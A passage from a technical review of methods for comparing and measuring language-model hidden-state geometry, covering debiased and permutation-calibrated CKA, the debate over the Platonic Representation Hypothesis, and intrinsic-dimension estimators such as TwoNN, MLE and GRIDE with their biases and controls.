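Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. On the brain data, debiased CKA was slightly positive for the correctly matched scans but zero for the shuffled responses and the magnetic recordings, so the apparent match between the classifiers and the magnetic recordings had been entirely an artefact.

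Debiasing takes little computation, so there is little reason to report ordinary CKA without it. But high-variance directions still dominate the debiased score. For example, the clouds [10z, x] and [10z, y] still score above 0.999.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

The shuffling that Murphy and colleagues used as a control can also serve as a correction. Gröger and colleagues developed it into a procedure that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

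1. Compute the score for the correctly matched clouds.
2. Shuffle the rows of one cloud, so that its texts no longer correspond to the other's, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put all the scores in order, including the original, and take the one at the 95th percentile as the threshold t. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201.
4. Report (score − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if the score is below t.

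A perfect score stays at 1, and any score typical of shuffled data becomes 0. For example, a raw score of 0.85 against a threshold of 0.81 becomes about 0.21. The shuffled scores make up the permutation null and also give a p-value. If k of the n shuffled scores are at least as high as the original score, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

Shuffling is fast because the Gram matrices are computed only once and each shuffle just reorders one of them. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles take 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. In their simulations, the calibrated score closely matched debiased CKA.

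The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a collection contains ten passages from each of 100 articles, free shuffling breaks up the articles, so the null no longer estimates what two unrelated models would score on grouped texts. The researcher should instead use a shuffle that preserves the groups. Tokens from a single text are even less interchangeable because neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the shuffle for a cloud within a text should also preserve the dependence between tokens.

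Comparing whole models introduces a further bias. Comparing two 32-layer models gives 1,024 pairs of layers, and researchers often report only the highest score among them. The highest of 1,024 noisy scores is above average even if no pair of layers is related, and deeper models have more pairs. Correcting each pair's score separately does not remove this bias. In simulations of pure noise with 2 to 128 layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the maximum of the separately corrected scores still rose with depth.

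Their solution is to include the selection step in the null distribution. In each round, they apply one shuffle to every layer of the second model, compute the whole grid of scores, and keep its maximum. They then set the threshold from these maxima. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between layers of one model, which separate shuffles would destroy. The same method suits any summary that picks the best match, including the matched average that Potter and colleagues used.

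### Are models converging?

Calibration has had its largest effect so far on a prominent claim about what models have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are becoming more alike in how they represent data, even when one learns from images and another from text. As vision and language models grow, the distances between their representations of the same items become more similar. The hypothesis is that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which Huh and colleagues liken to Plato's ideal forms. If this is true, the structure inside a capable model would reflect the world more than the model's design.

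Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibrated scores. They ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through 17 vision models and the images' captions through 12 language models, which gives 204 pairs of models. Each pair's score was the highest over all pairs of layers. The ratio of a model's width to the number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level differed greatly between models. For each measure, they computed how strongly the score rose with the language model's ability.

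| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On the measures that use all pairs of inputs, most of the apparent convergence came from the larger models being wider and deeper. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the −0.01 for debiased CKA suggests that little of substance remains. The trend for nearest neighbours barely changed. The chance level for that measure is k/(n−1), about 0.01 here, and does not depend on width.

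All 204 pairs still scored above chance, on both CKA and neighbours, so vision and language models do represent images and their captions somewhat similarly. But calibration removed the evidence that the overall similarity grows as models improve. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge in which items they place near each other. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because full convergence would imply agreement on neighbours but not the reverse. The evidence for convergence does not extend to the distances to those neighbours. RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, which responds to exact distances between close points, had raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near 0.

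*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion that convergence is only local. It argues that CKA and nearest-neighbour measures differ in two ways, so comparing their results cannot show which difference matters. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses their numerical similarities, while nearest-neighbour measures cover only close pairs and record which inputs are neighbours, but not how similar they are.

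To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole cloud but ignores distances. They used each cloud's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all its points, and measured the fraction of links that two clouds share. On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, this overlap generally rose with model size, as shared neighbours did. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs.

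They then made both measures stricter by giving each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the distance differed between the clouds. At a setting where a difference of about 10% cuts the weight to roughly a third, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At a setting ten times as strict, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. The weighting was bound to lower the scores somewhat, so the more informative result is that their rise with model size also flattened, at about the same rate for both measures. On this account, models come to agree on which items are related, both near and far, but not on how far apart they are.

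A minimum spanning tree is partly a local measure, though, because it always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. It must therefore overlap heavily with a measure of shared neighbours, which partly explains the correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. The two groups agree on distances, and this is the finding that matters for CKA, because inner products depend on distances. A CKA score can stay flat while two models become more similar in which inputs they place close together.

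Researchers still dispute how far these findings generalise. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) objects that the original evidence came from small, sparse datasets with one caption per image, and concludes that such data show shared coarse semantics rather than shared representations. With only 1,024 varied items, even a photograph's nearest neighbours may share little more than a topic with it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to. Both calibrated studies compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families only with vision models, so neither tested whether two language models grow more alike as they improve.

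## Estimating intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension (ID) describes a single cloud of points, unlike CKA, which compares two. Most language-model studies use ID estimators that need only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. These estimators are quick to compute and return a number even for clouds that violate their assumptions.

### From counting neighbours to TwoNN

One way to estimate the intrinsic dimension d of a point cloud is to count the points within a distance r of one point and measure how the count grows with r. If the points are spread evenly along a line, doubling r doubles the count. On a sheet it multiplies the count by four, and in a solid by eight. In d dimensions the count grows as r^d. However, an accurate estimate from this growth needs a number of points that rises exponentially with d.

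Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced TwoNN, which uses only two distances per point: r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. Picture the ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour lies somewhere inside, and if the density is constant there, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. A ball with a radius m times smaller has 1/m^d of the volume, so the nearest neighbour lies within it with probability 1/m^d. Writing μ for the ratio r₂/r₁, this gives

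P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

The formula does not include the density, so the density can vary across the cloud as long as it is roughly constant between each point and its second neighbour.

It follows that the natural logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d, so the simplest estimate from n points is

d = n / Σ log μ_i

Facco and colleagues calculate d slightly differently. They plot −log P(μ > m) against log m, which should give a straight line through the origin with slope d, and fit the line after discarding the largest 10% of the ratios. Discarding them matters when there are outliers. For 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest. For an evenly filled 14-dimensional cube, the estimate hardly changed, from 14.09 to 13.91.

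### A worked example

For example, five points might have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which add up to 0.423. The estimated dimension is 5 / 0.423, or about 11.8.

Halving each ratio's excess over 1 gives 1.025, 1.05, 1.01, 1.10 and 1.04, and raises the estimate to about 23. The estimate depends only on how nearly equal the two distances are, not on directions or coordinates, so multiplying every distance by ten would leave it unchanged. Anything that makes a point's neighbours more equally distant will raise it, even if the cloud has not gained a degree of freedom.

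Five ratios are far too few in practice. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give a confidence interval for the estimate. For these five ratios, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 24. They also replace n with n − 1 to remove an upward bias, which lowers the estimate here to 9.5. The standard error is about d/√(n − 2), so with 1,000 texts it is about 3% of d. These figures all assume that the model behind the formula is right.

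Estimating high dimensions also requires precise distances. The average ratio is d/(d − 1), which is 1.11 when d is 10 but only 1.01 when d is 100. The common 16-bit number format bfloat16 has rounding errors of up to about 0.4%, which is too coarse for distances this similar. Duplicate hidden states also cause problems because they make r₁ zero and the ratio infinite.

### Using more neighbours

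The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) that Levina and Bickel published in 2004 uses the distances T₁ to T_k from a point x to its k nearest neighbours:

d(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) × Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1

This method gives a separate, local estimate for each point. Each estimate is noisy because it uses only k distances. According to *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025), its variance is about d²/(k − 3), where d is the intrinsic dimension, so at k = 20 the standard deviation is roughly a quarter of d.

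A global estimate averages the local ones, and the result depends on how they are averaged. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean, but MacKay and Ghahramani showed that maximizing the likelihood means averaging the inverses and then inverting the result. In the example above, where k is 2, the five local estimates are 20.5, 10.5, 50.5, 5.5 and 13.0. Their ordinary mean is 20, while averaging the inverses gives 11.8 again. The difference shrinks as k grows.

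Even a correct average can hide differences in dimension within the point cloud. If half the points lie in a region of dimension 5 and half in a region of dimension 50, the global estimate is about 9, which describes neither region.

GRIDE, the estimator that Denti and colleagues devised, returns to a single ratio per point but takes it from more distant neighbours. It divides the distance to neighbour k by the distance to neighbour k/2. The larger ball holds twice as many points, so the ratio should be around 2^(1/d). The estimate is the value of d that maximises

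n log d + (k/2 − 1) Σ log(μ_i^d − 1) − ((k − 1)d + 1) Σ log μ_i

This expression has a single peak, so a simple numerical search finds it. At k = 2 it reduces to TwoNN.

TwoNN is the best choice when points are plentiful and noise is low, because it requires constant density over the smallest region. MLE is better for estimating the dimension around individual points. GRIDE is better for noisy data and for studying how the estimate changes with scale. MLE can also use a large k, but it uses every neighbour up to k. This includes the shortest distances, which noise distorts most, and makes the neighbourhoods of different points overlap more, so their estimates are less independent.

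### Plotting the estimate against k

Denti and colleagues used a spiral in three dimensions to show how noise affects estimates of intrinsic dimension. They placed 5,000 points along the curve, so the true dimension is 1, and added random noise to all three coordinates.

| Neighbourhood scale k | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 2 (TwoNN) | 2.99 |
| 4 | 3.01 |
| 200 | 2.70 |
| 500 | 1.56 |
| 1,500 | 1.00 |

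Over short distances the noise fills all three dimensions, so an estimate of 3 is correct at that scale. Over longer distances the curve dominates. TwoNN's confidence interval ran from 2.91 to 3.08, so a narrow interval does not show whether k suits the structure of interest.

The spiral is an imperfect test, however, because a very large k also lowers the estimates. When Denti and colleagues ran GRIDE on evenly filled cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions, the estimates fell towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grew to cover the whole cloud. A falling curve can therefore mean either that noise no longer affects the estimate or that the neighbourhoods are too large.

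A plateau, a range of k over which the estimate stays constant, is better evidence. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021), an earlier version of the work, Denti, Doimo and colleagues added noise to 50,000 points from a two-dimensional distribution. The estimate was about 2.85 at the scale of the noise, then levelled off near 2. Facco and colleagues look for a plateau by running TwoNN on smaller and smaller random subsets, which moves the neighbours further apart. Small subsets can make the estimate imprecise. On the spiral, TwoNN with five of the 5,000 points gave 1.71, with an interval from 0.69 to 4.37. GRIDE avoids discarding data.

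Studies of language models choose k in different ways. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) picks a value from a range in which the estimate is stable. For each training checkpoint, *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) picks the value at which the mean estimate across layers stabilises at its maximum. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) lets k vary from point to point. If k differs between two models, part of the difference in their estimates may come from k. Plotting each model's estimate against the full range of k shows whether one model's estimate is higher at every scale.

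### Too few texts for the dimension

In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is far away. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball needs a radius of about 0.01 to hold one point on average when the dimension d is 2, 0.40 when d is 10, and 0.83 when d is 50. At that size, most neighbourhoods extend beyond the edge of the cloud, where there are no points, so the number of neighbours within radius r grows more slowly than r^d and the estimate of d is too low. Keeping the radius at 0.1 would take 10^d points.

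Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and MLE on data of known dimension and found that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Researchers often respond by treating the estimates as lower bounds, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) does with its TwoNN values. This is reasonable only when noise is negligible, since TwoNN gave three times the true dimension on the noisy spiral.

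Researchers have also tried to correct the bias. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes one method that estimates the dimension on random subsamples of several sizes and fits a curve to the results. Another method, DANCo, compares the data with simulations. For each candidate dimension m, it draws points uniformly from an m-dimensional ball, using as many points as the real dataset has. It then picks the m whose simulated points best match the data in neighbour distances and in the angles between the directions to neighbours. Because the simulated datasets have as few points as the real one, much of the bias cancels.

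*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) compared dimension estimators on 24 synthetic shapes of known dimension. DANCo's average error was 6.3%, compared with 11.1% for TwoNN and 18.8% for MLE. Noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours raised DANCo's error to 27.7%. Replacing DANCo's nearest-neighbour distances with GRIDE's ratio, at k = 10, reduced this error to 17.6%.

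The correction fails when the real cloud differs from the simulated ones in some other way. Huang and colleagues drew points from a 70-dimensional normal distribution and multiplied each by its own random factor, so that the points varied more in length. DANCo's estimate was 22.8, but it rose to 66.7 when they stopped matching the average angle between neighbours and matched only how tightly the angles cluster. The same failure could affect hidden states, which also vary in length, but these tests covered synthetic data, images and image classifiers, not language models.

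A newer estimator, from *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), had much lower bias than its competitors in that paper's experiments. Small samples still affected it significantly in high dimensions, and there is no theory yet of its finite-sample bias. For now, a researcher comparing point clouds should at least use the same number of points in each and check whether the estimates keep rising as texts are added.

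### Linear counts of dimension

Like the rolled-up sheet, a helix needs more principal components than it has degrees of freedom. A wire can be wound into a ten-turn helix and stretched so that it varies equally in height, width and depth. Its ID is 1, but describing it exactly takes three principal components. Its participation ratio, the effective number of directions that also sets CKA's chance level, is 2.99.

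If you flatten the helix to a tenth of its height, the participation ratio falls to about 2.0 and two components capture over 99% of the variance, but the ID is still 1. The participation ratio can also be lower than the ID. For a flat strip 100 times as long as it is wide, it is almost exactly 1, although locating a point on the strip takes two numbers. Massive activations can have the same effect on a cloud of hidden states by placing most of the variance in one direction.

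A nearest-neighbour estimate gives the helix's correct dimension of 1 only if the points are dense enough. With 100 points, the average spacing along the helix is more than twice the gap between turns. Many nearest neighbours then lie on different turns, which raises the estimate above 1.

Linear counts have a finite-sample bias of their own. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate formula for the participation ratio. For a language model, where every coordinate is available and only the texts are a sample, it becomes

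1 / measured ratio ≈ 1 / number of texts + 1 / true ratio

A true ratio of 200 would be estimated as about 141 from 483 texts and about 39 from 48. Their correction leaves out products in which the same text appears twice, much as debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrix. They tested it on last-token states from Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at every layer, although it still rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. The corrected ratio hardly depended on the number of sentences.

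Chun and colleagues call the participation ratio a measure of global dimensionality because it describes how the whole point cloud spreads. A global TwoNN or MLE estimate instead averages local measurements taken around each point, so two papers that both report a "global dimension" may have measured different things.

### The "intrinsic dimension" of fine-tuning

Research on fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular task, uses "intrinsic dimension" in a different sense. Janapati and Ji (2024) distinguish the two meanings in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can often reach nearly its best performance by changing a model's parameters only within a low-dimensional subspace. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of trainable parameters needed to do this, and it depends on the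 model, the task and the level of performance required. It isn't calculated from hidden states, so a low value doesn't imply that the hidden states have a low ID.

### Typical values in language models

ID estimates for language models are small compared with the width of the hidden states. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports IDs of 1% to 3% of the width, or 16 to 48 for a width of 1,600, across six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Viswanathan and colleagues found IDs of about 10 within a prompt and 40 across prompts for Llama 3 8B, which are about 0.25% and 1% of its width of 4,096. Since the estimators underestimate ID in high dimensions, these percentages do not show that the rest of the space is unused.

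The estimate also depends on where in the model one measures it. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) applied TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE to last-token states from 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. Estimates from the feed-forward blocks' outputs rose to a clear peak partway through the network and then fell sharply, while those from the running vector changed more gradually. The LLaMA and Pythia families had distinct profiles.

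The estimate also depends on the prompt. Janapati and Ji ran TwoNN on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied the number of solved examples in each. The estimates generally rose up to about five or ten examples, then levelled off or declined. When no two prompts shared an example, the decline persisted or became a plateau, so repeated text was probably not the cause.

Nearest-neighbour estimators often rank point clouds in the same order of dimension, but their values can differ, and other kinds of estimator can give far larger values. For images of handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues cite a study in which MLE gave 13.3 to 14.1 for the whole dataset, while a method based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, gave 66 to 152 for individual digits. An ID of 40 for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without the estimator, k and the number of texts, and it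 is comparable with a value from another paper only if all three match.

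## Checking what an intrinsic-dimension estimate responds to

Intrinsic-dimension estimates for a language model usually rise through the early layers and fall later. Many researchers have taken the rise as a sign that the model is forming abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the estimates must be responding to something else.

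### The argument that dimension cannot rise

TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all aim to estimate the pointwise dimension. Take a ball of radius r around a point x, and let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a randomly drawn point falls inside it. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of

log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

as r shrinks to zero. On a flat sheet the probability shrinks in proportion to r², so the limit is 2. The argument has four steps:

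1. Each layer is a Lipschitz map, which means that there is some constant L such that the layer never moves two points to more than L times their original distance. Linear maps, activation functions, softmax, normalisation and the addition of a block's output to the running vector all have this property, and so does any chain of them.
2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension. It sends the ball of radius r around x into a ball of radius Lr around the new position of x, so the new ball holds at least as much probability as the old one. The factor L only adds a constant to log r, and this constant becomes negligible as r shrinks.
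3. The dimension at each layer is therefore no higher than at the layer before.
4. In almost all the networks that researchers have studied, the estimates rise through the early layers.

If intrinsic-dimension estimates rise where the true dimension cannot, they do not track it even in relative terms. Many researchers accept that the estimates are too low but still trust their rises and falls, which would be reasonable if the bias were consistent across layers.

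A cloud might also consist of separate pieces with different dimensions, such as one piece for each category of image. The argument then applies to each piece. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the ID of single categories in ResNet-34, an image classifier, and those estimates rose too.

### Whether the argument covers language models

Standard self-attention is not Lipschitz over all conceivable inputs, so the paper's appendix restricts the argument to a bounded region, where attention is Lipschitz. Such a region can contain every hidden state a language model can produce, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length allow only finitely many.

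The last-token state is a more serious problem. The theorem treats each layer's output as a function of the previous layer's output, but a last-token state depends on the previous layer's states at every earlier position as well as its own. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence but don't adapt the theorem to it.

For example, suppose that each text has two tokens with vectors (0, a) and (b, 0), where a and b vary independently from text to text. The cloud of last-token states is a line. If an attention block adds the first token's vector to the last token's, the last-token state becomes (b, a) and the cloud fills a plane. Its dimension rises from 1 to 2, although the two input vectors together already had two degrees of freedom. The theorem limits the dimension of the last-token cloud to that of all the input vectors taken together, but the dimension can rise up to that limit.

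The theorem therefore applies directly to convolutional image classifiers, where the measurements used a layer's whole output. It does not rule out a rise in the intrinsic dimension of the last-token representations that most language-model studies measure.

### Why the exact dimension is zero

The paper's second result covers last-token states and does not need the Lipschitz property. Because the vocabulary is finite, the set of all finite texts is countable. Each text yields one last-token state per layer, so the set of possible states at each layer is also countable, and every countable set has dimension zero. The pointwise definition also gives zero. If a state occurs with positive probability c, every ball around it has probability at least c, and log c / log r goes to zero as the radius r shrinks to zero.

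The exact dimension of a language model's hidden states is therefore zero at every layer, so a rise or fall in an estimate cannot reflect a change in the exact dimension. This is the same conclusion as the Lipschitz argument's, but reached without that argument's gap. However, because the exact dimension is zero for every model, layer and collection of texts, it cannot distinguish between them. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the result to images, because they regard a digital image as an approximation to continuous light, whereas tokens are discrete by nature.

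### Effective dimension at a finite scale

One reply is that researchers want an effective dimension, which describes how a cloud varies at the distances a sample can resolve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token texts, so nobody could tell from a sample of 10,000 that the set is discrete. Denti and colleagues' noisy spiral is also a finite set, so its exact dimension is zero, but the estimates of about 3 at short distances and 1 at long distances are still informative. The paper on *DADApy*, a software package for estimating ID, describes the opposite case, a spiral that is one-dimensional up close and two-dimensional at a larger scale.

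A layer can raise the effective dimension without violating the theorem. Suppose 100 points lie on a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Most neighbours are several units apart along the strip, so a nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension is close to 1. A layer that stretches the width a thousandfold turns the strip into a square and raises the estimate to about 2. This layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the true dimension is 2 before and after.

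The reply is sound, but it means an estimate supports only a weaker claim, because a claim about effective dimension at one scale may fail at another. One scale may not even suit every layer of a model. For WavLM, a speech model, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* used one scale in the first third of the layers and half that scale in the rest. A jump in estimated dimension at that boundary could come from the change of scale.

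### What the estimates follow instead

To investigate what affects the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer also computed GRIDE at six scales, from k = 2 to k = 64, on the same 10,000 prompts and three models they had used to measure cosine similarity. In all three models, the average estimate rose in the early layers.

The distances between neighbours grew as well. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours increased by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th. Equal increases push the ratio of two distances towards 1, which raises the estimate. For example, adding 1 to distances of 1.0 and 1.1 halves the ratio's excess over 1 and roughly doubles the estimate. In the later layers, the distances to the farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

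The average length of the vectors grew with depth in much the same pattern as the neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion the likely cause of the growing distances. Expansion alone cannot explain the ID estimates, because doubling the length of every vector would double all the distances and leave the estimate unchanged. Expansion raises the estimate only if it changes the shape of the cloud, for instance by adding variation in directions where there was little before. In the convolutional image classifiers, vector lengths tended to shrink with depth, but the estimates still rose in the early layers.

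Two other possible causes of the rise, hidden-state width and average cosine similarity between prompts, did not fit the data. The width is 4,096 at every layer of all three models, so it cannot produce a rise. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, the estimates also hardly changed with the width of the surrounding space. The cosine similarity stayed roughly flat across layers.

The closest match was the entropy of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, a form of matrix-based entropy. It rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the ID estimates did, and the two profiles were also similar in image models. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that ID profiles are better understood as showing how a cloud's variance is distributed across straight directions than as measuring the dimension of a curved surface.

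This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is that two curves look alike, and any two quantities that rise and then fall over 32 layers will look alike whatever causes them. Other evidence suggests that ID and linear measures can diverge. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues, who studied models at different stages of training. They found that nonlinear ID tracked semantic compositionality, the way the meaning of a text depends on the meanings of its parts, while linear dimensionality tracked more superficial properties of the input.

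### The number of distinct final words

An estimate of effective dimension can also depend on how many different words the texts end in. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut four-sentence Wikipedia passages off at a chosen word in the fourth sentence and recorded that word's hidden state in Qwen3-8B. With 10,000 passages per class and k = 128, nouns had a substantially higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer.

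Nouns had a higher ID than prepositions in a sample that contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, the order reversed. The first result is therefore not good evidence that nouns have a richer representation because their meanings are more varied.

Their explanation rests on the assumption that hidden states of one word in different contexts lie closer together than hidden states of different words. The cloud then consists of one cluster per final word. If N passages end in n distinct words, with equal numbers for each, every cluster has m = N/n points, and a point has at most m − 1 neighbours in its own cluster. GRIDE compares the distances to neighbour k/2 and neighbour k, so there are three possibilities:

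- If k is less than m, both neighbours can come from the same word. The estimate describes how that word's hidden state varies with context.
- If k is at least m but k/2 is less than m, the nearer neighbour can come from the same word but the farther one cannot. The estimate mixes variation within a word with differences between words.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must come from other words. The estimate describes how the hidden states of different words are arranged.

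The crossover begins when k = m. Since m = N/n, this happens at

n = N/k

distinct words. For N = 10,000 and k = 128, the crossover begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 words. It ends when k/2 = m, at about 156 words. The comparison of nouns with prepositions fell on both sides of it:

| Sample of 10,000 passages | Distinct words | Passages per word | Neighbours 64 and 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions, unmatched | about 43 | about 233 on average | mostly the same word |
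| Nouns, unmatched | over 2,600 | about 4 on average | other words |
| Either class, matched | 25 | 400 | mostly the same word |

The unmatched comparison therefore contrasted the variation within single prepositions with the differences between nouns. The passage counts in the table are averages, and a common preposition such as "of" has far more than 233 passages while a rare one has far fewer. The matched comparison is fairer. It suggests that context changes a given preposition's hidden state in more independent ways than a given noun's, but it does not show which class has the more varied set of words. That would require a comparison beyond the crossover, for example with 43 words from each class at k = 512.

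To test the formula, Osman and colleagues kept the number of passages at 10,000 and varied the number of distinct nouns from 1 to 10,000 in eleven steps. They computed GRIDE at six scales from k = 16 to k = 512. Below the crossover, using more distinct nouns lowered the estimate, but above it, using more raised the estimate until it levelled off. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided and rose through the point predicted by the formula, which has no adjustable parameters.

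They conjecture that the estimate falls as nouns are added because each cluster then has fewer points and reveals fewer of the ways in which context changes a word. Small-sample bias would also lower the estimate, because neighbours within a sparse cluster are farther apart. The levelling off is easier to explain, since adding more nouns eventually barely changes the neighbourhoods. At k = 512, at least 99.4% of a point's neighbours must come from other words when there are 2,500 nouns, and 99.8% when there are 5,000.

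The crossover appeared at the same place with MLE, with a mixture of parts of speech, and in seven other models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers also checked the assumption about clusters by counting how many of each point's m − 1 nearest neighbours ended in the same word as that point. Nearly all did in the early and middle layers. By the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied samples, which is still far above chance but means the clusters overlap. All the texts were from English Wikipedia, so other languages and genres remain untested.

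These results support the common finding of a peak in the middle layers. This peak appeared both below and above the crossover, so it does not depend on whether the neighbours share a final word. The results cast doubt on another common finding, a second, sharper peak in the late layers. Samples at the crossover had this peak, and Osman and colleagues attribute it to neighbourhoods changing from one word to several.

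*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo et al., 2024) also reported a second, late peak in five models, using ordinary text. Ordinary text can contain all three kinds of neighbourhood at once. If "the" ends 5% of 10,000 passages, its cluster has 500 points, while the clusters for many rare words have only one or two. It is an open question whether this mixture produced the late peak.

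### Controls for an intrinsic-dimension result

Two sets of texts being compared should have the same final words, with each word ending the same number of texts in both sets. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that had "that" in place of "and", using four clauses per sentence in their main test. In six models, the nested "that" sentences had higher ID from around the middle-layer peak onwards. Lexical diversity cannot explain the difference because the final words were identical in the two sets.

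Each sample had 10,000 sentences, each ending in one of 65 verbs, or about 154 sentences per verb. The estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbors. If the states cluster by final word, the estimate therefore mainly describes how the preceding clauses affect the state of a single verb.

Text length needs matching too. Baroni and colleagues found that ID mostly rose with length across sentences of 8 to 13 words, sentences of 18 words and passages of 100 words. Other properties may be harder to match. Osman and colleagues suggest that texts from a specialised field could form a tighter cluster than general texts, and a simple word count would not reveal this difference.

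Researchers should also report several scales, including some on each side of N/k where possible. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), ID at small scales correlated strongly with how well models generalised and how closely their representations matched those of other models and the human brain. At larger scales the correlations tended to weaken and could change sign. Researchers should also define k, because Cheng and colleagues use it for the nearer of GRIDE's two neighbours and Osman and colleagues use it for the farther one, so k = 32 in Cheng and colleagues' paper is k = 64 in Osman and colleagues'.

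Shuffled text helps separate the effect of word order from the effect of vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each collection and cut the result into 20-token passages. This preserves how often each word occurs but destroys grammar and meaning. The last-token states of shuffled passages had low ID throughout the network, without the middle-layer peak of normal text. The frequencies of the final words therefore cannot explain the peak.

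One weakness of this comparison is that Cheng and colleagues chose k separately for normal and shuffled text. For Llama-3-8B on a collection of novels, they used 32 for normal text and 128 for shuffled. They found that halving or doubling k made little difference, but these two values differ by a factor of four. Plotting the estimates for both kinds of text over the same range of k would show whether the difference between them depends on the choice of k.

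An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, shows what ID estimates the architecture and the texts produce without learning. Cheng and colleagues found no ID peak in untrained models, and in Pythia the estimates grew and became more peaked during training. This control can also expose a lexical effect. The running vector starts from the token's initial vector, so even an untrained model's hidden states should cluster by final word. If two sets of texts differ in ID in the untrained copy too, the difference probably comes from how the researcher assembled the texts.

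An ID estimate should be accompanied by the entropy of the eigenvalues, computed on the same point cloud. If the two change together across layers or conditions, a redistribution of variance among straight directions may be enough to explain the result without a curved surface. If the ID changes but the entropy does not, the change is more likely in the local arrangement of points.

The linear measure must not depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Karasan tested parallel analysis, which decides how many principal components to keep by comparing the data with a copy in which each column has been shuffled separately. Rotating the hidden states, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the model's outputs and the eigenvalues unchanged, but it changed the number of components kept in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. Rotation does not change eigenvalue entropy or nearest-neighbour estimates.

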